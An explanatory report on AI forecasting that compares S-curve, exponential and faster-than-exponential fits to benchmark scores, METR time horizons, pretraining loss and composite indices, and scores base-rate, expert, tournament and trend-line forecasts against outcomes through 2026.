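Safety evidence can build up much faster for software than for cars. A developer again needs about 300 million uses without a fault to show that faults occur less than once in 100 million uses, but a popular program may reach that number in days. However, a wrong answer is easier to miss than a car crash and may go unnoticed for months, so 300 million uses without a reported fault are weaker evidence than 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

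## AI capability since 2019: has it followed an S-curve?

Forecasters can track driverless taxis by counting cars and rides, but to tell whether AI models are still improving, they first have to choose a measure of capability. Some measures would follow an S-curve even if progress never slowed.

### Why benchmark scores flatten

Researchers usually test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and report the percentage that each model gets right. Suppose a model's ability, a, grows by one unit a year without limit, and a benchmark has difficulty d. Test designers often assume that:

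score = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − d)))

As ability rises steadily, the score follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The table starts from an ability of zero.

| Year | Easy benchmark (d = 2) | Medium benchmark (d = 5) | Hard benchmark (d = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 88.1% | 26.9% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 11.9% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 50.0% |

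Between years six and eight, the score rises by less than two points on the easy benchmark and by 38 on the hard one, although ability grows by the same amount on both. An analyst would report a plateau from the easy benchmark alone or a breakthrough from the hard one alone.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, with the best models' scores clustered near the maximum. It also cites evidence that test questions have leaked into training data, which raises scores without a matching gain in ability. Scores can mislead even without such leaks. A study in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI-written code that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

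The Remote Labor Index is closer to real work. It measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

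That is very fast progress, but this index also has a maximum of 100%. The odds of success rose about 27-fold, from 1 to 39 to roughly 7 to 10. If they rose 27-fold again the next year, the score would reach 95%, and a third such year would add less than five points. The index should therefore flatten soon even if agents keep improving at the same pace.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

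METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a measure with no fixed maximum called the "time horizon", which Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

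P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The chance that a model succeeds on a task that takes a human t hours is P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the model's time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, and 80% of the time on tasks of length h·4^(−1/β). If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. This is also a logistic curve, but it describes how one model's success varies with task length, not how capability grows over time.

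METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Released | Time horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

AI models' time horizons, as measured by METR, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. An exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises faster than an exponential. METR also rejects a logistic curve, because it sees no sign of a slowdown and can't estimate a ceiling from early data.

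The horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error multiplies every horizon by the same number, so it doesn't change how fast they double. The trend could still be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

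The measured trend depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of the tasks involve software and have answers that a program can check. Time horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, but from different levels, and agents do worse on messy tasks.

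By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the time horizon can also saturate in practice. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. The models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

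### Pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how they measure the result on text the model hasn't seen. They take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

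loss = −(1/n)·Σ ln(pᵢ)

A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 10% has a loss of 1.46. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, here 4.3, which means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens. Lower values of both are better. Loss must also flatten eventually, because it has a minimum, which is above zero since nobody can predict text perfectly.

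*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, November 2026), gives the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, from METR (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from 2% to 14%.

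This is the opposite of what the usual scaling laws imply. They relate loss to the computing power used in training, C:

loss = E + k·C^(−α)

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and k and α are constants. If α is 0.05, using ten times as much computing power cuts the removable part by 11%, and another tenfold increase cuts what remains of that part by 11%. When computing power grows by a steady percentage each year, loss falls a little less each year. A steeper fall must come from something else, such as faster growth in computing power, better data or better training methods.

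gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an unexciting explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the steep fall will end when the company has used up its backlog. This fits the timing well, though gw presents it as the hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim to have proved it.

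The measurement may also be flawed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The post expresses doubt about this, and an error in the early measurements would not obviously explain a change that began in 2026.

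Loss also misses the gains from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models attempt tasks and receive rewards for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and raised the same objection to relying on loss alone.

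### Composite indices

A composite index combines many benchmarks. For the best-known one, the research group Epoch AI jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, using a formula like the one for benchmark scores above. The index has no maximum because researchers can add harder benchmarks when existing ones saturate.

The index's units are a matter of convention, however. Ten points near the bottom of the scale may not represent the same improvement as ten near the top, just as equal gains in IQ may not be equal gains in intelligence. A straight line on such an index could become a curve under another reasonable formula.

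Developers also train their models on skills that benchmarks test. Epoch AI compared four measures of capability and found that progress accelerated on three of them around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Progress on the fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, continued in a straight line. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The acceleration on the other three may therefore partly reflect what companies chose to train for.

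Scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to a METR assessment described in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that an analyst with data on only public models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump when it introduced its Mythos models. Data on unreleased models make it less plausible that a jump alone explains the rise. But *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data quite well.

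According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

The indices and the loss data also show different trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two composite indices, including Epoch AI's, did not. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output, so better prediction of text need not produce an equal gain on tasks. This is only a hypothesis, but it is a reason not to assume that the pace of AI progress changed sevenfold because the slope of loss did.

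### Three claims that progress was levelling off

In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon about 90 times as long as GPT-4's. Marcus's argument that making models bigger would not be enough was better supported, since reinforcement learning supplied much of the later progress. But this reinforcement learning is also deep learning, so the essay's title was wrong.

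Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's data later supported this claim for its own models. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the main exception. As a forecast, the claim would have failed in early 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall quickly. AI in general was not stalling even when Sutskever spoke, since progress on Epoch AI's index had roughly doubled in speed during 2024.

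On METR's original set of tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5, released less than four months later, had one of 138 minutes. That is almost exactly on trend, since doubling every seven months would have produced 140. Expectations fell anyway. GPT-5 disappointed many users when it came out in August 2025, and Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Scores on the Remote Labor Index later rose from 2.5% to 41.3%.

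These failures don't show that the next such claim will be wrong. All three are famous, and none included a threshold and a date. Someone who announced a plateau every year would be wrong until progress slowed, much as the IEA's flat projections for solar power will one day be right. Sutskever's claim also shows that one part of AI development can plateau while the whole keeps advancing.

### Rival curves two years out

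On METR's enlarged set of tasks, AI models' time horizon doubles every 196 days if the data start in 2019, every 131 days if they start in 2023 and every 89 days if they start in 2024. The table projects these three exponential trends from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. It also includes a curve that rises faster than an exponential and two logistic curves that start at the same level and growth rate as the 131-day trend.

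| Curve | Growth in two years | Time horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling of 40 hours | 7-fold | 37 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 39-fold | 208 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 131 days | 48-fold | 255 hours |
| First doubling in 131 days, each later one 10% quicker | 215-fold | 1,150 hours |
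| Exponential, doubling every 89 days | 302-fold | 1,610 hours |

The lowest forecast is about a week of full-time work and the highest is about ten months. The three exponential forecasts differ by up to a factor of 23, only because they use different starting years. Using the low or high end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 would roughly halve or double every figure in the last column except the first, which can't exceed the 40-hour ceiling.

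The fifth curve is the most sensitive. Its first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 131/0.1, or 1,310 days, and the horizon becomes infinite in mid-2029. Models would then succeed at tasks of any length. Starting the same curve with a doubling time of 89 days gives a horizon of about 490,000 hours by November 2027, more than two centuries of work. Small errors in the first doubling time make any number from this curve nearly worthless as a forecast.

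Past data also cannot rule out the first curve. With a ceiling of 40 hours, the percentage growth rate in November 2025 would have been only 13% lower than at the beginning, too small a drop to detect with such wide intervals.

Early results fit the faster curves better. Claude Opus 4.6 followed about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The exponential curves had implied 7, 8 and 10 hours, and the logistic curve with the 40-hour ceiling about 8. One model isn't enough to tell which curve is right, though, because the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 alone extends past 12 hours. Later, the best models passed 16 hours, above which METR doesn't consider measurements from this set of tasks reliable.

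### Successive S-curves

Some people expect AI progress to continue even though they accept that every method of improving AI will run out. They think each method follows its own S-curve, and a new method takes over as the old one levels off. If a new method arrived every three years with a ceiling ten times as high as the last, capability would grow about tenfold every three years, even though each method levelled off.

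Computer chips are a good precedent. Roman and Bertolotti note that processor clock speed and power plateaued or nearly did, but transistor counts kept growing because manufacturers put more cores on each chip. Their network model, in which related technologies raise one another's ceilings, can produce the same pattern. AI since 2019 also seems to fit it. Larger models drove the early gains, reinforcement learning drove later ones while OpenAI's pretraining barely advanced, and then pretraining sped up again.

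Almost any history would fit a series of S-curves, because a slowdown can be explained as the gap between two curves and an acceleration as their overlap. Each logistic curve adds three parameters, so two curves have six, while METR's revised estimates cover only 14 models. An analyst who can add another curve whenever the existing ones don't fit the data has the same freedom as a hype-cycle analyst who can call any failed technology a ghost or a phoenix. To make a forecast from successive S-curves, she would have to name the next method, say how much it will add and give a date by which it must work.

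One version of the argument makes a testable prediction. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026), a running series of posts, responds to METR's assessment of Anthropic by comparing companies on Epoch AI's public index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed constant. Anthropic had a similar change in late 2025. The post suggests that each company got a single boost from large-scale reasoning training, and that Anthropic's speedup need not have come from AI doing its research.

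On this explanation, Anthropic's index should keep rising at its new rate, which dprkay puts at 29 points a year, and so gain 58 points in two years. If AI is speeding up its own development, the slope should keep getting steeper. If the slope doubled again after one year, for example, the index would gain 87 points over the same two years. Scores in late 2027 could distinguish the two explanations, provided Anthropic doesn't change how it calculates the index.

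### The case for a slowdown

Past progress has depended on exponential growth in what companies put into AI, and such growth can't last. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on computing power this year and triples its spending every year. After five years it would be spending $2.4 trillion a year, and after ten years about $590 trillion, several times the annual output of the world economy. Cheaper chips would only delay the problem. Power stations and grid connections also take years to build, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name energy and data as bottlenecks that could plausibly slow progress or bring it to a plateau by 2030.

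Data may be the less obvious constraint. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the two effects multiply, efficiency improved by about 88% a year. Better model designs alone would have improved it by 24% a year.

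That is a strong reason to expect slower progress if companies run out of ways to improve their data. But Patel and Han used far less computing power than a leading company does, and they scored the models on fairly easy benchmarks. Much of the gain also came from selecting and filtering text, not just from adding more, and that work may continue after companies have used most of what people have written.

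If AI companies' sales disappoint investors, spending on AI could fall well before any technical limit is reached, as in Roman and Bertolotti's model of booms and busts. These companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, so a sudden loss of confidence would have a large effect on the computing power available a few years later and a smaller effect on models already in training.

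Growth could slow in this way without a ceiling. Suppose growth in computing power accounts for half of the growth in time horizons, measured on a log scale, and then stops. The doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to 262, and the forecast for November 2027 would drop from 255 hours to 37. The logistic curve with a ceiling of 40 hours gives the same forecast for that date, but the two would diverge afterwards because without a ceiling the time horizon would keep doubling.

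### The case for acceleration through AI research

AI now does part of the work of building better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this effect. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up.

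METR had access to internal data and staff, which makes its judgement more valuable than a curve fitted from outside. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't check the reasoning. METR also stressed that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

There are other signs of faster research. Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argued from this in July 2026 that individual researchers were more than twice as productive. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects that AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

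Faster research doesn't guarantee accelerating progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose every doubling of capability makes research *a* times as fast, but the next doubling requires *b* times as much research. Each doubling then takes *b*/*a* times as long as the one before. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 1.35, the ratio is 0.9, which produces the curve above that becomes infinite in 2029. If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is still 1.35, the ratio is 1.125 and progress slows, even though AI makes researchers more productive with every doubling. The main disagreement is therefore about whether *a* will stay larger than *b*, and we can't work out either number from a single measured speed-up of about two times.

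The parts of research that AI can't do also limit a. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would go only five times as fast. Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and METR's staff rejected every evaluation that models designed for them. Judging which research to pursue may be the slow part, and it is hard to train AI to do this because the results can take months to appear.

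But the limit moves as models improve, and the companies describe their own position inconsistently. Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in October. By the end of November, one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was saying that AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

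## Base-rate, expert and tournament forecasts of AI

Different curves fitted to the same capability data can give forecasts for two years ahead that differ by a factor of more than 40. Some forecasters avoid choosing a curve by asking how often similar things have happened before, and others collect predictions from many people and score them. Enough of these predictions can now be checked against outcomes to allow a first comparison with simple trend lines.

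### Davidson's base rate for human-level AI

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most thorough attempt to forecast advanced AI from base rates. Davidson estimated the chance that developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored how capable AI already was and based his estimate only on how much effort researchers had put in and their lack of success so far.

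In the simplest version, each year is one attempt. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/m and the next n years of work have all failed to produce AGI, counting the first, the chance in the following year is:

1/(m + n)

The chance of success in the next k years is then k/(m + n + k − 1). Davidson dated serious research from 1956, so 64 years had passed without success by the end of 2020. With m = 300, the chance of AGI was 1 in 364 for 2021 and 16/379, or 4%, for the 16 years to the end of 2036. Setting m = 2 gives Laplace's rule of succession, a much older formula, which puts the chance for the same 16 years at 20%. But it implies that the founders of the field had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year.

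Davidson used reference classes to choose m. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years to complete. Taken literally, that median implies m = 76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. However, a list of completed projects can't show how often such projects fail. Davidson called all his arguments of this kind "fairly weak" and preferred values of m between 100 and 1,000.

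He also tried other definitions of an attempt.

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A year of one researcher's work | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| An increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central forecast nearly quadruples between the first row and the last because Davidson expected computing power to grow quickly, so more attempts fall within the same 16 years. Suppose each attempt is a doubling of computing power and the first had a 1 in 50 chance of success. With 30 failed doublings by 2020 and ten more expected by 2036, the forecast would be 10/89, or 11%. Davidson's weighted average over all versions was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

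Nobody can score this forecast yet, but six more years without AGI have already lowered the calendar-year version's chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, even though AI models went from failing most school competition problems to solving research-level mathematics in that time. Davidson listed the formula's failure to account for such progress among the method's weaknesses, and intended the result as a starting point for people to adjust. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the model, called the model "useless" because there is no clear-cut "first trial" to assign a probability to. That seems too harsh, since the model at least shows that someone who wants a forecast well below 5% must have believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take hundreds of years.

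AI Impacts, a research group, has studied another base rate: how often a technology jumps far ahead of its previous trend. It measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If battery capacity had been rising by 2% a year and a new design raised it by 22% at once, the jump would be worth ten years. Large jumps are uncommon, so this base rate is useful for checking predictions of a sudden leap, but much less so for predictions of fast, steady growth. For example, a time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows almost sevenfold in a year without any jump.

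### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change and nuclear war. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier contests, mostly about geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known.

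The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. The first three are about benchmarks of competition mathematics, exam questions and reading comprehension. The last is about a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
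| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned a forecasting contest in 2021 with a similar result. Professional forecasters expected much slower progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks than occurred in the first year.

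The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air that year were 32 and 60 times too high. Across all the questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters.

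Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have beaten the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits simple formulas. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well trend lines forecast AI alone.

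### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts also surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them answered in October 2023. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the sample. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the respondents collectively gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. They gave the same odds for writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new work. The website now looks like a modest goal, since the best models complete about half the programming tasks that take a person 16 hours.

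The researchers' long-range forecasts are much less stable. The median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the time that deployment would take, but 69 years is a long time for deployment if machines are already better at every task. They also note that asking about the same event in a different way can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

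The published dates also depend on the analyst's choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst then fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves, and both steps involve judgement. For instance, if three people give median dates of 2035, 2050 and 2150, the median of those dates is 2050 but the mean is 2078.

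In a later survey, from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of these. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

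### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts about AI roughly every month since the summer of 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

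The outcomes so far come from Todd, except the time horizon, which comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
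| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | About 4% by end of 2025 (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All four forecasts were too low or look likely to be. The task-length forecast was exceeded around the end of the survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The best published result was 1.5 hours until METR published the 3.1-hour result on May 8.

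LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives experts' median forecast of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many experts with low forecasts relied on the base rate, which was one of the seven problems solved in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random, on average once every 25 years, the chance of another would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median near-term forecasts for AI were therefore almost the same as the historical rate for mathematicians, whether or not the experts used that rate.

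A quarter of the experts on the panel gave at least an even chance by 2030. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. That problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, solved it 20 months after the statement, slightly later than he had estimated.

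Some of the low forecasts may still score well because of how the question is worded. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many panelists thought this made the early dates almost impossible. If the organisers count a solution only after the award, a forecaster who gave a near-zero chance for 2027 will score well even though she was wrong about when the problem would be solved.

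The wording of a question about the overall pace of progress caused a different problem. Early summaries reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. Critics in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that panelists had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030, and the organisers corrected the report. A panelist could be sure that progress would be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

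### Forecasters who already expected fast progress

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast that year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the 421 respondents as fairly junior and unusually worried about AI. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | Latest value when forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
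|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

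AI Digest's readers made good benchmark forecasts, two of them almost exact. They did much better than the participants in the 2022 tournament, but the comparison is unfair. The tournament's participants were forecasting up to three years ahead, before ChatGPT existed, while AI Digest's readers were forecasting one year ahead and already knew about the latest reasoning models.

Respondents' accuracy about 2025 also had little relation to their views of the 2030s. Those who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions likewise had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who designed the tournament, had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback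 on questions about long-run risk is slow and that good short-run substitutes are hard to find.

### Trend lines as a rival

A forecaster who extrapolated past trends could have beaten LEAP's experts on the length of tasks AI can complete. The table starts from 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, continues METR's three trends for the 50% time horizon, and assumes that the stricter 80% horizon grows equally fast.

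| Doubling time | Data used | Forecast for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 3.7 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 5.8 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 10.9 hours |

The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, below even the slowest trend. Todd forecast six hours, close to the middle trend, and in October 2026 he judged his forecast to be on track.

The experts' longer forecast is harder to defend. They gave 2030 as the median date for eight-hour tasks, though the slowest trend reaches eight hours in August 2027. The superforecasters, who had been the more pessimistic group in 2022, gave 2028. The experts' two medians imply that the time horizon would double about every seven months until the end of 2026 and then take more than three years to double again. The medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert believed this.

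Some forecasts were too low because people expected benchmark scores to rise in a straight line. Todd says he made this mistake at first. He would have treated a rise from 10% to 12% as the same progress as a rise from 2% to 4%, when the equivalent was a rise from 10% to 20%.

But the choice of starting point for a trend line made a large difference on FrontierMath. The record was 2% in late 2024, jumped to 24% with OpenAI's o3 model and reached 41% at the end of 2025. Extending the growth in the odds from 24% to 41% gives a score of about 55% for September 2026, while starting at 2%, just before o3, gives about 90%. The actual score was 94%, close to the second forecast, but a cautious analyst would have had good reason to treat the o3 jump as a one-off.

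Revenue also grew faster than its trend. Many of AI Digest's respondents assumed it would double or triple in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

In one case, extending a trend line would have predicted change in the wrong direction. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs contests between AI systems and its best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's score in each round, where zero means equal to the humans.

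| Round | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In mid-2025 these scores suggested that AI was falling further behind. A year later the gap was too small to distinguish from luck. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger mention two guesses about when AI would match top forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, which looks much better now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reasonably objects that a separate claim of parity compares the latest AI with human forecasts from 2024. That objection doesn't apply to Metaculus's contests, where the people were competing live.

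### Forecasts that were too high

Some AI forecasts were too high. Forecasters slightly overestimated programming scores and overestimated public concern by more, but the clearest cases are bold public predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tally, counts four misses among the five predictions it considers settled. The misses include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and surpass any human by the end of that year. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, so its 20% success rate doesn't measure how accurate forecasters are in general. Three of the four misses were about the near future, and some may come true late.

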